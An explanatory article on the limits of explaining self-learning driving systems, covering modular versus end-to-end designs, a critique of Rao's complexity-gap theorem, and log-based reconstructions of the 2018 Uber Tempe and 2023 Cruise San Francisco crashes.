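# Why self-learning driving systems cannot explain their decisions in detail, and what can guide and explain them instead

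## What a self-learning driving system is and what it would mean to explain it

A self-driving car runs software that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. In a self-learning driving system, that software's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Such systems already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports the distance driven by Waymo, a robotaxi operator that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Makers can measure how well these systems drive, but they cannot yet provide detailed transparency, meaning an understandable account of how the system's inner workings produced a particular decision.

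Two things can partly replace that account. The first is high-level principles, which are general rules for behaviour that people can state and check without reading the network. An example is the rule in Germany's ethics code for automated driving that human life comes before property. The second is explainable AI, a family of techniques for recovering some of the missing detail. How much detail is missing depends on the system's design.

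### One braking decision in two designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) past a row of parked vans when a cyclist rolls out from between two of them, 18 metres ahead. The car brakes and stops in time.

In a modular system, separate parts do separate jobs. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide the work into perception, localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control, and many designs add a step that predicts what other road users will do. Each part passes its result on in a format that a programmer chose. An engineer who opened the log after the stop could read something like this (the numbers are made up):

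- Perception: cyclist, 18 m ahead, 1.5 m to the right of the lane, moving left at 1.5 m/s.
- Prediction: cyclist enters the lane in 1 second.
- Planning: at constant speed, collision after 1.8 seconds. Swerving left, conflict with an oncoming car. Braking at 4 m/s², stop after 12.5 m, which leaves 5.5 m to spare. Choose braking.
- Control: brake pressure for 4 m/s².

This is a great help in finding faults. If the car had hit the cyclist and the first line of the log read "plastic bag", the engineer would start with perception. But the log of a modular system records only what each part outputs, not how the part produced it. In a modern car the perception part is usually a trained network itself, and the log doesn't show why the network produced the label "cyclist" and not another.

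An end-to-end system has far fewer interfaces between components. One trained network turns sensor data into control commands or into a trajectory, a planned path with a position and speed for each moment. A diagram by Vanhoucke in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows how EMMA, a research model from Waymo, takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. In the cyclist example, waypoints set at half-second intervals would be 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 metres apart on the road. The shrinking gaps show that the car is about to brake and how hard, but nothing in them refers to a cyclist. The network has only layers of numbers between the images and the waypoints, and nobody assigned those numbers a meaning.

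Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that EMMA can also output a list of objects. The list is of limited help in explaining a trajectory, because its appearing next to the trajectory doesn't prove that the trajectory depended on it.

Developers gave up human-readable connections between a system's parts mostly because they made the driving worse. In early systems, a programmer decided in advance what the software could record about another vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. No other information about the vehicle reached the planner, which chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that his company once preferred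 explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but moved away from them because it found human values so hard to write as code. The alternative is to let training determine what the parts pass to each other. The result is an embedding, a long list of numbers that the next part can use but that has no labels for a human reader.

Commercial systems in 2026 sit between the two designs, and their makers disagree about the right balance. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end networks, while Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this judgement, since Axios notes that the standards it wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start. The companies'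 systems probably differ less than their marketing suggests. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public.

Waymo's design is a hybrid. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes parts that exchange both embeddings and readable items, such as objects and road elements. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both going into the component that generates driving actions. So an engineer could find the cyclist in the object list and still not know whether the car braked because of that entry or because of something in the embeddings. The readable items are also useful for checking. A separate onboard validation layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and it can block a bad one without anyone knowing why the main network proposed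 it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a set of hand-written rules and may itself be partly opaque.

### Where the behaviour comes from

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it by example, engineers feed it a recorded scene, compare its trajectory with the one a good driver took, and compute an error L. Then they replace each parameter w by w − η · ∂L/∂w. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how the error changes when w goes up a little, and η is a small step size, so every parameter moves slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this over an enormous number of scenes. In reinforcement learning, the system drives in a simulator instead, and rewards and penalties take the place of the recorded driver. Waymo uses this method too, and also trains large "teacher" networks, too big for a car,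 and then smaller "student" networks to reproduce their performance. Nobody writes a rule such as "brake for cyclists who come out between parked vans". If the finished network behaves as though it had that rule, the rule exists only as the joint effect of its parameters, and nobody has written down where it stops, for example whether it covers a person pushing a bicycle.

The term "self-learning" suggests to many people a car that keeps learning as it drives. *Law and Ethics*, a page from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, uses the term in that sense. It states that the systems also acquire knowledge in operation, so people cannot always determine where a learning outcome came from. Such a car could brake differently a month after an inspector tested it.

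Bodies concerned with vehicle rules have leaned against letting systems learn while in operation. Krid (2021), setting out the position of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, listed "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed" among its demands. This is an interest group's position, not law. When a UN working party discussed the FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs its own approval if the software is relevant to a vehicle's certification. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), guidance from UNECE, the UN body whose forum writes international vehicle rules, recommends that makers validate AI systems before deployment and renew certification before an update significantly changes a certified function.

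As far as such documents show, engineers train the driving systems on the road in 2026 before deployment, and the parameters stay fixed while the car drives. At Waymo, software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and engineers use those records to retrain the network, which they then test in simulation. The new version reaches the road only after the company's safety review has found no unreasonable risk. The stop for the cyclist is therefore not hard to explain because the network has since changed, as an engineer can load the same version and replay the same sensor data.

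### Access and understanding

Engineers can print every parameter in the network and every intermediate number in the calculation that made the car brake. If the network has ten million parameters, the parameters alone would fill 20,000 pages at 500 to a page, and someone who read the whole printout would still not know why the car braked. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the size of such networks and the high level of abstraction at which they represent things. Older AI programs worked with explicit symbols, and a person could often follow their reasoning from premise to conclusion, but a trained network has no such chain of reasoning to print.

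Being unable to explain a system's decisions is different from keeping the system secret, though people often confuse the two. If a company refuses to hand over its software, a court can order it to, but no order can produce an understanding that the company itself lacks. Better tools may improve that understanding, though there is also a formal argument that an accurate explanation of a complex system cannot be shorter than a certain length.

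Engineers can still learn a good deal by experiment. They can edit the cyclist out of the recording, run the network again and see whether the car brakes. They can also move the cyclist back by five metres, or turn the bicycle into a scooter. Each run shows only how the network responds to one change in one scene. A thousand runs give a useful picture of how the network behaves, but they don't show how it works inside.

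### Who is asking

Whether this matters depends on who wants the explanation and what they will do with it.

A passenger wants to know, within a second or two, that the car stopped for a cyclist and has not broken down. A safety driver, who must take over if the system fails, more urgently needs to know what the car will do next time. Both rely on a mental model, their own picture of how the car works. Kuznietsov and colleagues say the aim is for people to trust the car as much as its abilities justify, since a driver who trusts it too much will misuse it. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe interfaces that use light, sound, pictures or text for this purpose. One sentence of explanation is enough here, and 20,000 pages would be useless. But a wrong sentence does harm, because someone who hears "stopped for cyclist" when the network reacted to a van's shadow will expect the car to stop for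 the next cyclist too.

Engineers need to know what inside the system caused a fault, because they have to fix it and judge whether it will recur in other scenes. Of the four audiences, they come closest to needing full detailed transparency.

Crash investigators rely on the data a car stored to establish a sequence they can defend: what the sensors picked up, how the software processed it, and when the brakes came on. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully automated driving, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, require a data recorder. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the month before, would set the recording interval for images at seven seconds either side of an event. Those images would show a cyclist, for example, and the moment the car slowed, but not what the network did with the images.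 An end-to-end system may have no readable intermediate result to store.

Regulators have already begun to govern self-learning driving systems without detailed transparency, asking mostly about the system as a whole and much less about individual decisions. The new UN rules require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it in service. The vehicle must also perform at least as well as a competent human driver. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road-safety agency NHTSA summarised the draft rules, also lists a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Neither list requires manufacturers to explain how a network reached a single decision. Even the French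 expert who pressed for transparency in the 2022 debate on the FIA paper stressed being able to check that such systems work well, which can be done from outside the system.

### What counts as an explanation

The audiences need such different things that an explanation can satisfy one of them and still be false. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the decision. Suppose the display reads "braking for cyclist", and engineers remove only the cyclist from the recording. If the car no longer brakes, that is good evidence that the display was right. If it still brakes, because the network was responding to a van's brake lights, the explanation was only plausible, though a passenger could not have told the difference.

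An after-the-fact (or "post-hoc") explanation comes from a separate method applied to a system that wasn't built to give one. An engineer might take 10,000 logged decisions and fit a short rule to them, such as "brakes when an object is within 20 metres and getting closer". Kuznietsov and colleagues call this kind of stand-in a surrogate model. If the rule agrees with the network 97 times in 100, it is a fair summary of the driving, but the stop for the cyclist could be one of the decisions where they disagree. Even where they agree, the network may have braked for some other reason.

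A system is interpretable by design when its decisions have to pass through quantities a person can understand. If the planner receives only the object list, any braking for the cyclist must depend on the entry "cyclist, 18 m ahead", and an engineer can read that entry to see what the planner acted on. One robotaxi project has built such a layer from concepts, which are human-readable labels such as "close to cyclist". Waymo's hybrid has readable objects but doesn't meet this definition, because embeddings also reach the same component and the decision can bypass the objects. Even a strict design explains only what happens after the readable quantity, and leaves how the network got from pixels to "cyclist" as obscure as before.

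For the car and the cyclist, this leaves three questions. Why can't someone with every parameter and sensor reading explain in detail how the network came to brake? How far can a principle such as putting life before property govern the car without that explanation? How much of it can explanation methods recover, and for which of the people who ask?

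## A formal limit on short explanations of complex systems

Even an engineer with every parameter and sensor reading can't explain in detail how the network came to brake for the cyclist, for four practical reasons. The network's many parameters act jointly, it probably spreads features over many units, some causes of its behaviour lie in the training data, and it may rely on features that people have no word for. Better tools could reduce all four problems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, claims that there is also a mathematical limit that no tool can remove: an explanation much simpler than the system must be wrong about it somewhere. The theorem is correct but too weak to support the paper's conclusions about regulation.

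### Four practical causes of opacity

The number of parameters matters more because the effect of each depends on the values of others, so an engineer can't study them one at a time and add up the results. Ten million parameters form about 50 trillion pairs, and pairs are only the simplest combinations. The same difficulty arises in experiments on whole parts of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that an analyst can find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. An engineer who found a group of units that responds to bicycles wouldn't know whether the car would have braked without those units.

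Superposition makes a network's individual units hard to interpret. A unit (or neuron) is one of the network's intermediate numbers, and a feature is a property of the input that those numbers represent, such as "cyclist" or "wet road". If each feature had its own unit, an engineer could read the feature directly from that unit. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features have to share units.

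Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features. It could use the values (1, 0) for "cyclist", (−0.5, 0.87) for "wet road" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "roadworks". Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. When several features are present, their pairs add up. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each current value by the matching value in that feature's pair and adds the two products. A cyclist alone gives a reading of 1 for "cyclist" and −0.5 for each of the others, so the rule "above zero means present" works. It also works for a cyclist on a wet road, where the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. But if all three features are present, the pairs cancel to (0, 0) and every reading is zero.

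So the arrangement saves space as long as the features rarely occur all at once. But a single unit's value can be ambiguous, because the first unit shows −0.5 for both a wet road and roadworks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are well suited to sharing, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Small artificial networks definitely use superposition in some situations, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). For large language models, Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis, partly because units can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough units for all the features. Whatever the cause, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes units with several unrelated meanings as a key obstacle to finding the features a driving planner uses.

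Some causes of a car's behaviour lie in the training data, outside the finished network. For example, the car may brake early near parked vans because human drivers did so in a few hundred of the training recordings. The direct way to test a recording's influence is to remove it, train again and compare the results. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible, and testing ten million recordings one by one would take ten million training runs. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate how the network's parameters, and so its output, would shift if one recording counted slightly more in training. *PAD* (2026) applies such an estimate to driving and simplifies it further by holding the earlier parts of the network fixed and considering only the parameters that produce the trajectory. The estimate therefore leaves out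 any effect a recording had on earlier steps, such as how the network recognises bicycles.

Even unlimited retraining wouldn't always give a clear answer. As Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, chance affects the starting values of the parameters and how the software groups the examples during training. The same data can therefore produce different networks, so removing a recording might change the braking in some training runs but not others.

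Features without names are the hardest of the four to illustrate from driving. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and their best examples come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and people have yet to work out the general idea behind it. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title, so exceptional players can learn at least some of these features. A driving network might respond to some combination of parked vehicles, road width and shadow that no driver has ever named. An engineer who labelled it "narrow street" would predict the car's behaviour wrongly when the network responded to that combination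 on a wide street, or didn't respond on a narrow one.

Barez and colleagues regard the current limits of research into network internals as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but Rao's limit would remain even if researchers solved all of them.

### The theorem and its proof

Rao treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every possible input. For a driving system, the input would be a set of sensor readings and the output a trajectory. An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and that people can understand. Rao measures how understandable an explanation is by its length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. A function that outputs "brake" for every input has a very low K because one line of code is enough, while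 a function with a million unrelated exceptions has a high K.

Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most the length of a translator program, which doesn't depend on f. But there is no general method for computing K. Writing a program for f shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but a shorter program may exist.

Rao's main result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the computer model, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is by contradiction:

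1. Suppose g is simpler than f by more than c bits and still gives the same output as f for every input.
2. Then f and g are the same function, because a function is fully determined by its outputs.
3. The shortest program for g, which has K(g) bits, therefore also computes f.
4. So K(f) is at most K(g).
5. This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler, so f and g must differ somewhere.

The result follows almost directly from the definition. If a short program could do everything the network does, the network's function would be simple.

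The definitions also limit what the theorem covers. An explanation has to match the system on every possible input, including camera images of pure static that no car will ever record. Rao measures how hard an explanation is to understand by its length, although a short program can be harder to follow than a longer one with clear parts. Rao also compares only outputs, so a program that produced every trajectory by a completely different calculation would count as a perfect explanation, even though it would not be faithful to how the system works.

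Rao also proves that a perfect explanation exists and that its minimum length is exactly K(f). The network's own code is a perfect explanation in this sense, though usually not the shortest. The theorem therefore shows only that any explanation shorter than K(f) must contain some error, not that detailed explanations are impossible. Whether people could read an explanation of length K(f) depends on the people and on how large K(f) is.

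The theorem also doesn't show that a short explanation must be very inaccurate. It guarantees only that the explanation's output differs from the system's for at least one possible input, and the difference can be tiny. If the output is "brake" or "don't brake", any difference is a mistake, but two trajectories can differ by a thousandth of a millimetre. The minimum error Rao derives from the theorem is the smallest possible distance between two different outputs, so for trajectories it is practically zero, and it doesn't grow with the complexity of the system. Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The proof requires the minimum error to exceed the negligible level once a system is complex enough, which doesn't follow for trajectories. Rao's conclusion is therefore a weak basis for objecting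 to a legal duty to explain.

### How long the description of an arbitrary rule must be

Some rules lose a great deal when stated briefly, and a counting argument shows why. Five yes/no features of a traffic scene (cyclist ahead, red light, wet road, oncoming car, vehicle close behind) can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A braking rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so 32 bits are enough to state any such rule. Because each answer is independent of the others, there are 2³² different rules, about 4.3 billion.

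There aren't enough short descriptions for all the rules. The number of descriptions with fewer than 32 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹ = 2³² − 1, which is one less than the number of rules, so at least one rule needs the full 32 bits. Most of the others need nearly as many, since there are only enough descriptions of at most 22 bits for fewer than one rule in 500.

For a rule about n yes/no features, the table has 2ⁿ one-bit entries. With 20 features, that makes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes.

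Approximation doesn't help much with such rules, though Rao overstates the point. Rao presents a theorem that, for nearly every arbitrary rule, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table is wrong about at least a quarter of the combinations. This is false as stated, because an explanation could copy three quarters of the table and answer "no" for the rest. It would be wrong about roughly half of that last quarter, or about an eighth of all combinations.

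Rao's counting argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the table. For 20 features, that is 189,000 bits, or around ten pages of text at 8 bits per character. The same calculation shows that, for nearly every rule, no single sentence of 125 characters can be right about more than 52% of the combinations, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

### When the form of an explanation is too simple

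An explanation can also fail because it has the wrong form, even if the rule is very short. A common form is the weighted sum, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributes to braking and predicts braking if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a planner compares two features: the route turns right at the next junction, and the car is in the right-turn lane. If both hold, the car is where it should be, and if neither holds, it can carry straight on. If exactly one holds, the car is in the wrong lane and the planner brakes. Call the weights of the two features w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. To match the planner, the weighted sum has to meet four conditions:

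- Neither feature holds, no braking: 0 ≤ t.
- Only the route turns right, braking: w₁ > t.
- Only the lane is a right-turn lane, braking: w₂ > t.
- Both features hold, no braking: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the conditions for the two braking cases gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. But if both features hold, w₁ + w₂ must not exceed t. So no choice of weights can match the planner in all four situations. The maximum is three, which weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5 achieve, because the sum is then wrong only when both features hold.

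Barez and colleagues trace research into such limits to Minsky and Papert, who studied in 1969 what particular network designs could and could not represent. Their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. A weighted-sum explanation still can't represent the lane rule, even though the multi-layer network it explains can do so easily.

The weighted sum fails because "the route turns right" has no fixed effect. It leads to braking in one lane and prevents it in the other. Rao's theorem isn't the reason, because the rule is tiny: brake if the two features differ. Adding a term with a weight of −2 that applies only when both features hold fixes the sum. But with 20 features there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 triples. Counting every combination, from the empty one to all 20 together, gives 1,048,576 terms. The table has the same number of entries, so in the worst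 case an explanation that covers every interaction is as long as a list of every case.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary rules

Any network that fits in a car is far simpler than a randomly filled table, the kind of rule for which Rao's argument is most discouraging. A network with ten million parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 160 million bits. Those parameters, together with the code that runs the network, are a program for its function, so K can't be much higher than that. An arbitrary yes/no rule about black-and-white pictures of only 1,000 pixels could need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, a number with 302 digits.

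Training probably makes the function simpler still. In a commentary for Oxford's physics department, Louis explains that networks can fit almost any function to their training data, so they must have a bias that selects among the functions that fit. This bias favours simple functions, and his team used Kolmogorov complexity to measure it. Rao accepts that simple functions have equally simple perfect explanations, and also allows for data that fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If inputs with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the length of an accurate explanation grows with an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

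The complexity of traffic doesn't by itself mean that every good driving system needs a long explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that a nearly optimal model can have a completely faithful explanation much shorter than any description of the true task. The proof starts from a simple model and constructs a reality that differs from it very slightly, on two outcomes that take extremely long to describe. Any full description of that reality is therefore very long, but a model that ignores the difference still performs almost as well as possible.

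No one knows how far a real driving network could be compressed. The shortest program for the ten-million-parameter network would fill about 800 pages if it were a tenth as long as the parameters, but only about eight if it were a thousandth as long, and an engineer could at least try to read eight pages. Since K isn't computable, failing to find a short program wouldn't prove that none exists.

### Explaining one decision

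Someone who asks why the car stopped for the cyclist only needs an explanation that holds for that scene and similar ones. Rao calls this a local explanation, which has to match the system only near one input, while a global explanation has to match it on all inputs. Local explanations are never harder to provide than global ones, because any global explanation also works locally.

Rao goes further and claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood it covers, but the proof holds only for small neighbourhoods. Suppose that moving the cyclist by one metre changes the planned braking by at most 0.5 m/s², and that an error of 0.5 m/s² is acceptable. Then "the car brakes at 4 m/s²" is accurate enough for every position within a metre of the cyclist's real one. To cover ten metres, the proof divides the neighbourhood into patches and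 gives each patch its own constant, but it leaves out the bits needed to store those constants. About ten constants are needed if only one variable changes, and about 10²⁰ if 20 variables can change over a comparable range. A local explanation is therefore short only when the neighbourhood is small or the system behaves regularly within it.

There is a further weakness, which has nothing to do with length. "In scenes almost identical to this one, the car brakes at 4 m/s²" is short and accurate, but it only repeats the decision. The person asking wants a cause. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) describes a method that gets closer, by searching for regions of the camera images that pass two tests. If only those regions remain visible, the planned trajectory should stay almost the same, and if they disappear, it should change substantially. For the stop in question, the method might pick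 out the bicycle and the front of the van. That would be good evidence about which parts of the images the decision depended on, though not about what the network represented there. "Cyclist" and "moving object" would occupy the same pixels. (Heat maps, which colour an image by how much each part mattered, have the same limitation.)

This kind of explanation may be enough for a crash investigator, but not for an engineer who must predict what the network will do in scenes outside the neighbourhood.

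### Explanations that are only approximately right

The theorem guarantees only that a short explanation is wrong somewhere, and the errors may all be on inputs the system will never meet. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a reply to Rao in a newsletter on AI assurance, gives the example of a system that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation of that system could be right about every scan a clinic will ever take and wrong only about combinations of measurements that no eye can have. For a car, the harmless errors would be on inputs such as images of static. The reply adds that the explanation stays reliable only while the system keeps meeting the same kinds of input, which a new type of sensor or a deliberate attack could change. The first snow or a new city could also change the inputs to a driving system.

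This defence is weaker for driving than for retinas, because the decisions that people most want explained are often the unusual ones. Suppose that at only one junction in 1,000, the car is in the right-turn lane but its route goes straight ahead. The explanation "it brakes when the route turns right and the car is not in the right-turn lane" then matches the planner at the other 999 junctions, but fails at the one where a passenger wonders why the car is braking. Small error rates also add up. If a planner makes ten decisions a second, an explanation that is wrong once in a million decisions is wrong about once in every 28 hours of driving.

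Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar accepts that explanations may never catch up with complexity, but considers this less of a problem than it seems because models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect, though an incorrect explanation is little help to an engineer looking for a fault.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the more pessimistic claim that the valuable part of a language model's ability is identical to the part nobody can explain. Rao's theorem doesn't support so strong a claim, because a trade-off between length and error doesn't imply that an explanation has to leave out the valuable parts. The paper still describes local and approximate findings as useful for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots. *A Mathematical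 Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a principle of "explanatory optimism" about understanding most of a model's behaviour, but as a conjecture that researchers still have to formalise and prove. Until someone settles the question for driving networks, engineers can only measure how well a particular explanation predicts what the car will do in scenes that weren't used to produce it.

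## What crash investigators could and could not reconstruct

Crash investigators have to explain one event rather than predict what a car will do in new scenes, and with a modular system they can start from its log. After the crashes in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, investigators could tell from the logs how the system had interpreted the scene and which rule it then followed, but not why its interpretation was wrong.

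### Tempe: a pedestrian the system never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

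| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
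| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The changes of label did so much damage because the system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It normally used both the label and those positions to predict the object's path. Together, the earlier positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Without them, the system had a single position and no direction of travel, so its prediction depended on the new label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary.

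The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (19 metres per second) and, judging by the speeds in the log, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than that, so the software started what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back braking while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, which also gave the operator time to take over. Uber told the investigators it had feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

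The operator got no alert when this second began. She had been looking down toward where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. When the suppression ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and the design didn't allow full braking just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

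Besides the one-second delay, Uber had weakened the braking by limiting how quickly it could build up, to 5 m/s³. Even without the delay, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2. Uber later removed action suppression and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. All of this can be worked out from the log and the design rules, without looking inside a network.

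### What the Uber log left unexplained

The log doesn't show why the system labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB report gives two reasons, and neither is satisfactory. The first is that there was no crosswalk, and the system's design took no account of people crossing elsewhere. This explains the wrong path predictions well, but not the wrong labels. The report also notes that the system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so it must have been able to recognise at least some people away from crosswalks. The second reason is that object identification is "a challenging task" for any automated driving system, but that applies to every misclassification and so doesn't explain this one.

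The classifier may have been confused by the bicycle, or by the angle from which the sensors saw the pedestrian. An engineer could have tested such guesses by editing the recording, for instance to remove the bicycle, and running the same software again. The investigators did ask Uber what difference its later changes would have made, and Uber ran the crash data through a version of the software from September 2018. By Uber's account, the new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that the new software would have handled the scene better, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the run doesn't show what had misled the old classifier.

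The investigators also depended on Uber for the record of the crash, since the company supplied the data summary and a playback of the sensor data. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit belonged to the NTSB's vehicle automation group for the crash, as did a director from Volvo. The NTSB could check some of Uber's data, such as the car's speed, against Volvo's control modules, and the two agreed, but it had no second source for the labels. Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance systems whenever it was driving, so the Volvo module that would have recorded their activity contained no data about them.

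### San Francisco: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on these events with a Californian regulator. One, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers what the company told officials. The other, by the engineering consultancy Exponent, analyses the technical causes, though the public version has long redactions.

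In Exponent's explanation of the second movement, the car's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car the object had hit. To work this out, the software looked up where it had been tracking the object just before the impact. But at that moment the lidar sensors (which measure distance with laser light) detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and registered a side impact.

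If the car had correctly registered a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. It registered a side impact instead, which triggered a milder response: pulling over and stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so it didn't need to move. However, the onboard map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the software classified the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph.

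The log also shows why the car stopped the second time. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's movement, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The monitoring software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. The system never identified a person under the car after the collision.

Classification errors mattered less here than in Tempe. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable person, including objects it couldn't classify. Exponent therefore concluded that the system's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian hadn't contributed to the wrong response. This part of the system had no similar safeguard against errors in an object's position.

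A camera on the left side of the car showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Here too, the public version of Exponent's report gives no reason for what the trained parts did.

The car's prediction of road users' movements raises a similar problem. Cruise used a deep-learning model, trained end to end, to predict their paths from their tracked movements and other information about the scene. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, but not whether the two would meet. That omission is a design choice that an investigator can explain, but explaining how the model arrived at those paths would require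 interpreting its parameters.

### The same log can support different conclusions

People can disagree about what a log proves even when it is clear. Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that, with the delay in the brakes included, the robotaxi would have missed her if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before its own impact with her. At that moment, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her, she had just landed in the robotaxi's lane.

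Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, built a single timeline from the two reports and drew much harsher conclusions. He objects that Exponent's standard of comparison shifts between a highly capable robot that can safely accelerate towards a pedestrian because it predicts she will be gone in time, and a human driver who couldn't have reacted fast enough.

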